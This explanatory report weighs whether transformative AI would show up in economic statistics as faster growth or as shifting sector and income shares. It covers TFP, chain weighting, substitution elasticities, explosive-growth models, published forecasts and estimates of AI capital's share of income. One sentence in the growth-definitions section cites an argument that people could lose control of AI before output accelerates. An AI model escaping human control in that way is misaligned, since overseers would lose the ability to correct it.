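# Growth Rates or Sector Shares: How Transformative AI Would Show in Economic Statistics

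## What growth rates and sector shares measure

The effects of a new technology appear in economic statistics mainly as changes in growth rates and shares. A growth rate measures how fast an economy's output rises each year. A share measures how much of that output comes from one sector, such as farming or computer manufacturing, or how much of the income from it goes to one group, such as the owners of capital. Economists who want to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) is changing the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution watch both measures, but they disagree about which would show such a change.

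The disagreement stems from a puzzle about computing, whose price kept falling rapidly even after productivity growth had weakened in many countries. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the price of a fixed amount of computing power since the days of hand calculation. After inflation, the median price for machines from 2000 to 2006 was about four million times lower than for machines from the 1970s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the fall slowed only from the mid-2010s, roughly a decade after productivity growth had weakened.

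US income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that rate barely changed as computing improved. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) contrasts this steady growth with the increase in computing power. A desktop computer now holds about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* asked on the blog Conversable Economist whether anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

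AI could show up in economic statistics as faster growth, as a shift in who produces output or receives income, as both, or as neither. The result depends partly on AI and partly on how statisticians build the measures.

### Output, productivity and substitution

Value added is a producer's sales minus the cost of the inputs it buys from other producers. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's national accounts, a firm sells a kayak for $1,000 and spends $400 of that on fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. Its value added is $600, which goes to its employee as pay, to the government as taxes and to the owner as profit. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all producers. It also equals the value of all final goods and services, because the price of the kayak already includes the cost of the fiberglass.

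Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, and real GDP removes the effect of price changes. If a country bakes 100 loaves at $2 each one year and 102 loaves at $2.20 each the next, its nominal GDP grows 12.2% and its real GDP grows 2%. BEA's *Glossary* defines the implicit price deflator as the ratio of nominal to real GDP, times 100. In the bread example, it rises from 100 to 110.

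Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. If a bakery turns out 103 loaves in the hours that used to yield 100, its labor productivity has risen by 3%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, connects the two measures with an approximate formula:

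growth of labor productivity ≈ growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + (labor's share of income × improvement in the skills and experience of the workforce)

Suppose the bakery also has 3% more machinery per hour of work, capital receives a third of its income, and the bakers are the same people as before. The extra machinery then accounts for one percentage point of the 3% growth in labor productivity, and TFP accounts for the other two. Heavy spending on data centers could therefore raise labor productivity without raising TFP. Because TFP is a residual, it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology. The formula weights each input by its share of income, on the assumption that competitive markets pay each input what it adds to output, so measured TFP growth also depends on income shares.

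The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how strongly buyers shift toward a good or an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If streaming gets 10% cheaper relative to cinema tickets and viewers watch 20% more of it relative to cinema, σ is about 2. If σ is above 1, the two goods are substitutes and the share of spending on the good that became relatively cheaper rises, while if σ is below 1, they are complements and that share falls.

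The same number describes how tasks combine in production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model output as the joint product of many tasks with σ below 1. For two tasks and a σ of one half, their formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. With 10 units of each, output is 5. Raise the first task a hundredfold, to 1,000 units, and output comes to 9.9. Make the first task unlimited and output stops at 10, the quantity of the second. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks of this kind, which production cannot do without, so that the scarcest of them limits the total.

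### How growth adds up

One identity ties growth rates to shares. The growth of real GDP is the sum, over all goods and services, of each one's share of spending times the growth of its quantity:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Take a sector that receives 5% of spending and grows by 40% a year, while the other 95% of the economy grows by 1%. Real growth is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.95%. The small sector contributes 2 points of that, about two thirds of the total. (The identity is exact only for very small steps in time. Over a whole year in which one sector grows by 40%, the formula that BEA applies gives about 2.7% if spending shares hold still.)

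Next year's total growth depends on what happens to the fast sector's 5% share. If each sector keeps growing at its current rate but the price of the fast sector's product falls so far that its share drops to 2%, total growth falls to 1.78%. If the share rises to 20% instead, total growth reaches 8.8%. A sector can therefore keep improving very rapidly while adding less to total growth each year. The identity also holds for sectors instead of goods, with the growth of each sector's real value added weighted by its share of value added. That version suits AI better because much of what AI companies sell goes to other businesses and is not a final good.

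Until the 1990s, BEA computed real GDP using the prices of a single base year. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, illustrates the problem with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. (NIPA stands for national income and product accounts.) Consumers spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10% a year, while orange output stays constant. Under fixed prices, computers are still valued at their original high price, so their weight in the total rises as their output grows. After twenty years, the measured growth rate is 8.7% and still rising toward 10%, although consumers still spend half their income on oranges.

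Chain weighting fixes this by updating the weights every period. The version in BEA's *Glossary* (2016) takes its weights from two adjacent years and links the yearly changes into a series. For computers and oranges it gives 5% every year, which is half of 10% plus half of zero. US growth in 1998 was 6.6% when measured at 1992 prices, but just under 4% with chain weighting. Fixed weights can also understate growth when the base year comes at the end of the period, after prices have dropped. Manufacturing grew by 1.7% a year between 1977 and 1987 when measured at 1987 prices, but by 2.7% with chain weighting.

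Chain-weighted components do not add up to the chain-weighted total, so dividing one by the other does not give a share. Jones gives the example of investment in equipment and software, which rose from about 6% of GDP in 1950 to about 10% in 2000 at current prices. The ratio of this investment to GDP, with both in real terms, rose from about 3% to nearly 12% over the same period. With enough further progress in semiconductors it could pass 100%, which is impossible for a share. A sector share therefore means a sector's value added divided by GDP, with both at current prices. Because it measures money, it can fall even when the sector produces far more than before.

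### Three things called a share

"AI's share of the economy" can mean the share of output produced by firms that make AI, the share produced by sectors that use it, or the share of income that goes to capital, either AI capital alone (chips, data centers and models) or all capital. People easily mix these up, and a small made-up example shows how misleading that can be.

In a hypothetical economy with total spending of $100 billion, each billion is 1% of GDP. Translation agencies collect $6 billion in fees and pay $1 billion of it to AI companies, which for simplicity buy no inputs of their own. The price of AI then falls to a quarter of its old level. The agencies use twice as much of it and cut their wage bill from $4 billion to $2.5 billion. The result depends on whether the agencies can keep their fees at $6 billion or competition forces the fees down, in this example to $4 billion. If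 fees fall, clients spend the savings on other things.

| Billions of dollars | Before | After, fees unchanged | After, fees fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added of AI companies | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value added of translation agencies | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Wages at the agencies | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Income of the agencies' owners | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Owners' part of the agencies' value added | 20% | 55% | 29% |

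In both outcomes, the quantity of AI in use doubles and the share of the firms that make it halves. The sector that uses AI gains share if it can maintain its fees and loses share otherwise. Either way, owners take a larger part of the agencies' value added because wages have fallen. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that AI's role in the economy was shrinking, while someone who saw only the last row would conclude that capital was displacing labor. The second conclusion is better supported, though the 55% and the 29% suggest very different degrees of displacement.

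The two income shares can also move in opposite directions. Jones (2025) reports in *AI and Economic Growth* that in the United States over the past 25 years, the share of GDP paid to capital rose a little while the share paid to computers fell. AI capital could repeat that pattern if its price falls and the income from using it appears as profit in firms classified under retail or insurance.

Figures for the first two shares are hard to get. The US national accounts have no line item that identifies AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), economists at BEA, point out that most research covers the uses of AI and that little is known about its production. They suggest a satellite account, a supplementary table that regroups the official data around a theme. BEA already publishes several, including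 one for the digital economy, which made up 10.0% of GDP in 2022 according to SUERF's *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP*. An AI account would measure the production of AI, while the gains of a hospital or a bank that uses AI would remain in the figures for health care and finance.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, instead divide the economy into an upstream sector that innovates and a downstream sector that covers all other production. AI can make upstream research more productive, and it can give downstream firms more software and similar intangible assets to work with. An upstream gain may look like growth of the AI industry, while a downstream gain is spread across sectors that nobody would label as AI.

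### Transformative AI, and where the positions divide

In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026), a monthly set of US indicators, uses a similar definition but adds that the change must happen in a vastly shorter time. Some researchers also set a numerical threshold for growth. This makes the term easier to test, but it builds into the definition the disputed assumption that the growth rate is the right measure. The tracker follows both growth rates and shares. Its growth measures cover output, TFP and labor productivity. Its shares include the capital share of income and the share of computing equipment and software in the capital stock, which is a share of wealth rather than of output or income.

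People disagree first about whether a change as large as the Industrial Revolution must raise the growth rate, or whether it could happen with growth at 2% a year, as electrification and computing did. The answer depends largely on whether a sector that improves quickly gains or loses share. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If so, AI would have a shrinking share and a limited effect on total growth for as long as such tasks remain. Others doubt that prices are a fair guide to value, since the price of a good reflects the value of the last unit sold, and the first units may have been worth far more. People also disagree about how much of AI's benefit real GDP would leave out, whether steam, electricity and computers are good precedents,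 and why productivity growth slowed in the 2000s while computing kept getting cheaper. Even those who agree on where the economy is heading can disagree about which statistic would change first.

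## The case for judging AI by the growth rate

The Industrial Revolution appears in the historical record as a rise in the growth rate of world output, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% a year after 1850. People who would judge AI by growth expect a similar acceleration, and they have a theory of why AI could cause one when electricity and computers did not.

### Definitions that use growth

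Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of advanced AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, a factor taken from the Industrial Revolution. World output now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20% to 30%, which would double the economy in less than four years. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. If governments banned it, growth could stay at 3% and the software would still count as transformative. A measured acceleration would therefore be good evidence that transformative AI had arrived, but continued slow growth would not quite rule it out.

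Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) uses the same figure but requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, such as an economy doubling its output after losing half of it in a war. Output here means what statistical agencies measure, provided that they work at least as well as those of rich countries today and include new kinds of products.

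*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower bar of TFP growth at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If TFP normally grows by about 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. An AI that achieved this would meet their definition of transformative but fall far short of Cotra's.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses growth to measure how abrupt the change is. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth averaging 19% a year over four years. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI output triples every year and simply adds to human output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts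 at about 1, total output grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% in successive years. If human output grows by even 1% a year, the economy doubles over the first four of those years and the takeoff counts as slow, even though growth was still in single digits two years before that doubling was complete. Past accelerations were nearly all slow in this sense. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, when estimates of output are very rough.

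All of these definitions use output as the indicator, but Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people could lose control of AI before output accelerates.

### Why machines that replace workers would raise growth

Davidson argues that the long record of 2% growth in income per person is weaker evidence against a forecast of 30% than it seems, because the steady rate is recent and has a cause. World output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. For most of that time, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Around 1880 people began to have fewer children as they became richer, which broke this feedback loop. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could pay for extra AI workers and the loop would start again.

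The trend by itself is weak evidence, because a curve that fits the data well reaches infinite output in 2047, which cannot happen. The mechanism deserves more attention, and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains it in detail.

At present, machines and workers are complements. A firm that keeps buying machines without hiring will soon have idle machines, so each new one adds less than the last. An economy can use its savings to build more machines but not to add workers, so long-run growth in output per person depends on technology that makes each worker more productive.

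Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest version, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output that each unit of capital and each worker produces. As capital accumulates, the workers' part becomes negligible and output is close to Y = AK. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, because they need no workers to run them. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, both capital and output grow at the rate

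g = sA − d

Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20% a year. The table compares it with an economy that has the same saving and wear rates but still needs workers, whose number is fixed, so 1% more capital raises output by only a third of 1%. Technology does not improve in either economy.

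| Year | Output if machines need workers | Growth in that year | Output if machines replace workers | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 106 | 6.3% | 120 | 20% |
| 5 | 127 | 3.8% | 249 | 20% |
| 10 | 146 | 2.4% | 619 | 20% |
| 20 | 172 | 1.2% | 3,834 | 20% |

The first economy never gets past 224, because at that level a quarter of its output only replaces worn-out machines. The second keeps growing at a steady pace, and its growth speeds up if its machines also improve, which raises A. As it grows, labor's share of income in this model also falls toward zero.

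The result depends heavily on A. The US economy produces about 40 cents a year for each dollar of capital. If a fully automated economy did no better, the formula would give 5% growth, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. Growth of 30% therefore requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a computer as powerful as the human brain would cost about $15,000 for each worker it replaced, if AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. In their model, growth then exceeds 30% a year as long as the economy saves at least a fifth of its output, which many Western countries have done. By the same formula, a cost of $50,000 would raise the required saving rate to about 46%. The estimate of the brain's computing power is a best guess, so this calculation shows that explosive growth is possible but not that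 it is likely.

Trammell and Korinek add that full automation can eventually arrive even if machines never become cheaper. Wages rise as the economy grows, so a robot that costs too much today may be worth building later. Until machines can do all the essential work, though, the essential tasks that still need people can hold growth down.

The same holds for anything else that nobody can produce more of, such as land. If its share of income stays fixed, capital that grows in line with output contributes its own share of total growth, and technology has to supply the rest:

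g = growth of technology + (capital's share × g)

At today's capital share of about one third, technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 1.5%. If labor's share also goes to machines and natural resources keep 5%, the same technology growth produces output growth of 20%. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely soon, since natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that share is not clearly rising. But if land and machines are complements, land's share will rise as machines multiply, and land will eventually limit growth.

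### Adding automated research

So far machines have replaced workers only in production. They could also replace researchers, but Trammell and Korinek find that this alone may raise growth less than expected, because ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that, in the US economy, each 1% of growth in research effort sustains only about a third of 1% of growth in technology. By that estimate, automating research while production still needed workers would raise long-run technology growth from a third of population growth to half.

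The temporary effect could be much larger. If AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months.

Automating both production and research has the strongest effect. A rough test is to add the percentage gain in output from 1% more capital to the percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort. If the sum exceeds one, the growth rate rises as the economy expands. Today the sum is about 0.33 + 0.33, or 0.67. With production fully automated and a 5% resource share, it is about 0.95 + 0.33, or 1.28. Erdil and Besiroglu use this argument to show that explosive growth does not require ideas to become easier to find. In some growth theories, more researchers would not help much because there are other limits,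 such as experiments that must be run one after another.

These feedback loops may also take time to matter. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster innovation raises labor productivity by well under 1%, because research still depends on physical tasks. They regard this as a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

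### What growth counts that shares can miss

The growth rate includes gains wherever in the economy they occur. In the earlier example of a $100 billion economy, AI companies' share halved while the translation agencies' fees fell by $2 billion. If the agencies translate as much as before, their clients get the same translations and have $2 billion more to spend on other things. If the displaced translators also find equally productive work, real GDP rises by about 2%, so the growth rate shows a gain even though AI companies' share fell.

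Measuring growth also does not require deciding what counts as the AI sector, as measuring AI's share does. A bank can buy a fraud detector from an AI company or build one itself. The choice changes the size of the AI sector but need not change total output.

However, a growth rate does not show what caused it. If the economy grew 30% a year, full automation would be the obvious explanation, but an increase from 2% to 2.5% could come from AI, immigration, an economic recovery or a revision to the data. Growth is therefore a better test for very large effects than for the moderate ones many economists expect.

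### How far apart the forecasts are

Published forecasts of AI's effect on annual growth differ by a factor of about 400. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 of them. Ten are between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, including those from Goldman Sachs, the OECD, the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Two are between 2.5 and 3 points. The other two are 18% and 30%, but these are total growth rates, so the extra growth is a few points smaller. Some forecasts are for TFP and others for labor productivity or GDP, but this explains little of the gap.

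Most of the gap comes from how much work the forecasters assume AI will do. The lowest forecast, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, starts from estimates that AI can affect 20% of US tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of the labor costs of those tasks would cut all labor costs by about 1.2%, and total costs by 0.7%, over a decade. At the high end, Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. Raising all of Acemoglu's estimates somewhat could not produce such growth, because people would still do most of the work.

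The 30% figure comes from *GATE* (2025), a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at the research group Epoch AI. It links investment in computing to the automation of tasks, and growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of them. But the model also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, which is close to US GDP and far more than investors actually spent. Erdil himself does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, though he expects it later.

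Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. But in an expert survey that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. The organizers had shown respondents growth rates for the 20th century and had not asked about AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could replace workers.

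The range has not narrowed in 2026. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from the AI company Anthropic's institute, describe three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, even without rapid progress in robotics. The researchers present these as illustrations and assign them no probabilities. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use gave a result close to the substantial scenario. All three scenarios use the same equations, so people who agree on the economics can still expect very different growth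 if they disagree about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it.

### Telling an investment boom from higher productivity

GDP counts a new data center when a company builds it, whether or not anyone ever does useful work with it. Growth could therefore rise because people expect AI to be valuable, before it has made anyone more productive.

The objection that an investment boom could also raise growth is weaker against a threshold of 30% than against a lower one. A boom adds to growth only while investment keeps rising. If spending on data centers rises from 1% of GDP to 3% over two years, it adds about one percentage point to growth each year, or less if the country imports the equipment. If spending then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing. To lift growth from 3% to 30% this way, investment would have to rise by more than a quarter of GDP in one year, and by a similar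 amount the next year to keep growth at 30%.

For smaller increases, productivity helps separate the two explanations. If a builder hires unemployed people to put up a data center, output and hours worked both rise, and output per hour may hardly change. Once the data center is running, the extra equipment can raise labor productivity even if total factor productivity (TFP) stays the same. RAND analysts note that adding equipment in this way, known as capital deepening, does not always produce lasting efficiency gains, and that economists generally regard TFP as the best proxy for technological progress.

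Suppose GDP grows by 4% in a year and hours worked by 1%, so labor productivity rises by about 3%. If capital per hour rises by 6% and capital receives a third of income, the extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of that rise. With no change in workers' skills, TFP growth accounts for the remaining point. If TFP usually grows by 1% a year, these figures are no evidence that AI has made production more efficient. The TFP threshold of Brynjolfsson and colleagues would correctly exclude this boom, but someone looking only at GDP might mistake it for the start of an acceleration.

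TFP has the opposite problem in a fully automated economy. In the example with 20% growth, capital also grows by 20% and receives nearly all income, so it accounts for nearly all the growth and TFP hardly rises. An economy that doubled every four years could therefore fail the TFP test. Labor productivity and the persistence of growth are better guides in that case. Output per hour of human work would still rise rapidly, and growth would continue as capital accumulated, whereas it slows when machines need workers.

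## The case for judging AI by shares of output and income

An economy in which machines did all the work would pay nearly all its income to their owners, whether it grew by 3% or 30% a year. This is the main reason to judge AI by shares. Growth can rise for many reasons, but a lasting shift of income from workers to AI capital suggests that machines are doing work that employers used to pay people for. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of the adoption of AI agents. That goes too far, because market power can also lower labor's share, but the argument can be made more carefully.

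### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) uses "singularity" to mean the point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He had tested for it in an earlier manuscript of the same title (Nordhaus, 2017), with a threshold of 20% growth a year.

Production needs labor, energy and materials as well as information, so the effect of cheap computing on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and those other inputs. If σ is above 1, computing takes a rising share of spending, extra output pays for more computing, and growth accelerates. If σ is below 1, computing's share falls and further progress in computing eventually adds little to growth.

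Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, a σ of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time that capital's share of income passes 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. This happens because capital, the fast-improving input, gets more and more weight. But capital's share rises slowly. At this σ, effective capital per worker (the amount of capital times its productivity) has to rise almost 8,000-fold to take the share from 40% to 80%.

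The 2017 manuscript applies six tests to US data that end in 2014 or 2015:

| Test | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | Capital that gets cheaper gains share only if firms switch to it easily | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | This is the acceleration itself | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
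| Capital's share of income is rising | Income goes to the input that is taking over production | Yes: by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Rapidly improving machines accumulate faster than output grows | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Computers and software displace other kinds of capital | Yes, but slowly |
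| Productivity is accelerating outside the IT industries | If statistics miss improvements in the computers that other industries buy, the gains should appear there | No |

Only the two tests that measure shares came out positive. Nordhaus extended both trends to estimate when they would reach the level at which growth takes off in the simulation. Capital's share of income would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century to reach its level. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and the 2021 paper reaches the same conclusion.

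Nordhaus's tests have held up better than his projected dates. He calls his extrapolation primitive, and it assumes that capital's share will keep rising at its pace before modern AI. If the share rose by two percentage points a year instead, it would go from 40% to 80% in 20 years. He also did not know why the share had been rising. His figure counts all income other than pay as capital income, including housing rent, mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses.

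The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker uses three of the six tests, the one for productivity growth and the two that measure shares. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio might rise at first if machines multiplied before they raised output much, but in a heavily automated economy each machine would probably produce more over time, and the ratio would fall.

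### Two measures of AI capital

A rise in the total capital share could come from housing or oil. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) look instead at AI capital, meaning the software, data and computing power that make up a working AI system. They again divide the economy into an upstream sector, which here produces AI capital, and a downstream sector, which uses it.

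Progress upstream makes AI cheaper, and the upstream sector lowers the price further by using AI to build better AI. Downstream firms can then use more AI in place of workers, but only after a delay while they redesign their processes and retrain their staff. Bontadini and colleagues propose measuring upstream progress by the fall in the rental price of AI capital, and using AI capital's share of income to indicate how far downstream firms are substituting it for labor.

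The rental price is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. Suppose a server costs $100,000, investors require a 5% return, 20% of the server wears out each year, and the price of an equally capable new server falls by 30% a year relative to other prices. To break even, the owner has to charge 5% + 20% + 30% of the purchase price, or $55,000. A year later, an equally capable server costs $70,000 and rents for $38,500, so both prices have fallen by 30%. (The formula in the paper subtracts the price decline instead of adding it, which contradicts the paper's definitions, but the two prices fall at the same rate either way.) In a competitive market, economists can therefore use the price of AI services to track the price of AI systems that their owners never sell.

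### How a lower price changes the shares

Let r be the rental price of AI capital, w the wage, K the amount of AI capital and L the amount of labor. When wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price, firms that minimize their costs use about σ% more AI capital per worker:

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ

AI capital receives rK in income and workers receive wL, so the ratio of their shares is

AI capital share / labor share = (r/w) × (K/L) = constant × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

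Taking logarithms gives the equation that Bontadini and colleagues use:

ln(AI capital share / labor share) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w/r)

When the rental price falls, each unit of AI capital earns less, but firms use more units. AI's share rises only if σ is above 1, because the extra units then outweigh the lower price.

For example, suppose AI capital receives 10% of income and labor the other 90%. If the rental price of AI then falls by 90% relative to wages, w/r rises tenfold.

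| | σ = 1.5 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital per worker | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| AI capital's share of income | rises from 10% to 26% | falls from 10% to 3.4% |
| Labor's share of income | falls from 90% to 74% | rises from 90% to 96.6% |

In both cases, AI makes the same progress and firms use much more of it. An analyst who saw only the price would not know whether AI was taking income from workers, and one who saw only the 3.4% might think that firms were abandoning AI. With both figures, an analyst can estimate σ, which measures how easily AI replaces labor. An early estimate would probably be too low because many firms would not have finished reorganizing.

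### What the estimates imply

AI is too new for such an estimate, so Bontadini and colleagues used data on older digital technology. They compared changes in rental prices and income shares in nine industries across twelve countries, averaged over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They left out the information industry because substitution might work differently there.

The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.54 between all capital and labor, 0.82 between information and communications technology (software, computers and communications equipment) and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software alone and all other inputs. All three are below 1, so by these estimates digital capital's share of income would fall as it became cheaper.

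With more than two inputs, a single σ is not enough, because a change in one price affects how much firms use of every other input. Bontadini and colleagues divided inputs into labor and three kinds of capital and estimated Morishima elasticities, which measure how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one changes. All twelve are between 0.38 and 0.89. The elasticity between labor and digital capital is 0.59 when the price of digital capital changes, so a 10% cut in that price would raise labor's share relative to digital capital's by about 4%.

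Other evidence is mixed. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys in which the median elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor is around 0.5. Nordhaus found σ above 1 between information capital and other inputs, but possibly below 1 for equipment since 2000. The singularity he models requires σ above 1.

Bontadini and colleagues also simulated 40 years of income shares under three assumptions about prices:

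| Assumed price changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Digital capital falls by 0.6% a year, as in 2011–2019 | Labor's share declines slightly |
| Digital capital falls by 10% a year | Digital capital's share reaches zero within 30 years and labor's share rises |
| Digital capital falls by 20% a year and other intangible capital, such as organizational know-how, by 10% | Both kinds of capital lose share and labor's share rises further |

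The exact zero is an artifact of the simulation, which changes each share by a fixed number of percentage points a year when prices change at a steady rate. With a constant σ, a shrinking share would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

A bigger problem is that the estimates describe how firms used computers before modern AI. The paper acknowledges that AI could change how firms combine tasks, as Amazon did in retailing, and push the elasticities above 1, which would lower labor's share. The simulations are a reasonable guide to AI that works like cheaper software, but not to AI that can do tasks that have so far needed people.

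For the second measure, Bontadini and colleagues built a price index from 21 AI models released between March 2023 and March 2026, excluding two as outliers. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The price per token of leading models fell by about 24.5% a year, with an uncertainty range from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. Adjusted for the models' growing abilities, the price fell by 38.5% a year, with a range of 14% to 56%. Prices might have fallen even faster for buyers who do not need the best model. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $45 per million tokens in March 2023, while DeepSeek's R1, a more capable model, cost $1.37 in January 2025. R1 was one of the two excluded models because DeepSeek had set a low price to enter the market.

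The adjustment for ability is questionable because it makes the 38.5% figure depend partly on where an index's scale happens to start. It divides each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and is suitable for ranking models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as about 15% better. If the scores were 30 and 50, the same gap would make GPT-5 count as 67% better, and the adjusted price would fall much faster.

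### AI capital hidden in cloud bills

When a firm buys its own AI servers, it makes an investment, and the income the servers generate counts as its capital income. A firm that pays for AI over the internet instead has an ordinary expense, like a power bill. Value added excludes such purchases, so none of the payment counts as the firm's capital income.

Suppose a freight company pays $70 million in wages, earns $2 million from its own AI servers and spends $8 million on cloud AI. Its measured AI capital income is 2.9% of its wage bill. Bontadini and colleagues would add the $8 million as payment for "shadow capital" that the company uses but does not own, which raises the figure to 14.3%. That is probably somewhat too high, because part of the fee pays for the provider's electricity and engineers. But the uncorrected figure has a worse flaw, because it would drop to zero if the company sold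 its servers and rented the same computing power, even though the company used as much AI as before.

The missing income appears in the cloud provider's accounts instead. The two errors roughly cancel out across the whole economy, so they affect the total capital share much less than the shares of individual sectors. They make AI look more concentrated in the technology industry than it is. They can also make σ look too low, because statisticians miss AI capital that downstream firms started using as prices fell. This weakens the evidence for a σ below 1, though nobody knows by how much.

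The 2025 revision of the international standards for national accounts fixes part of the problem. A software license that lasts a year or more counts as the user's investment, as does a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware if the user bears the risk of operating it. But firms buy most AI by the token or by the hour, and those payments remain ordinary expenses.

A few AI developers also account for most investment in frontier models, so national figures may mainly describe those firms. Bontadini and colleagues checked this by separating software producers from other businesses in US data for 1987 to 2024. Software capital's share of income had risen sharply since 2017, but much of the increase in digital capital's share came from software producers, and the share rose only modestly in the rest of the economy. When the researchers added other businesses' cloud payments, those businesses'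 share rose noticeably faster. Digital capital has therefore probably spread further than official figures suggest, but this is only weak evidence about AI because the data did not separate AI from ordinary storage and computing.

### Who receives the income

Unlike growth rates, shares show who gets paid for production. If output rises by 5%, the growth rate is the same whether the gain goes to nurses or to the owners of data centers.

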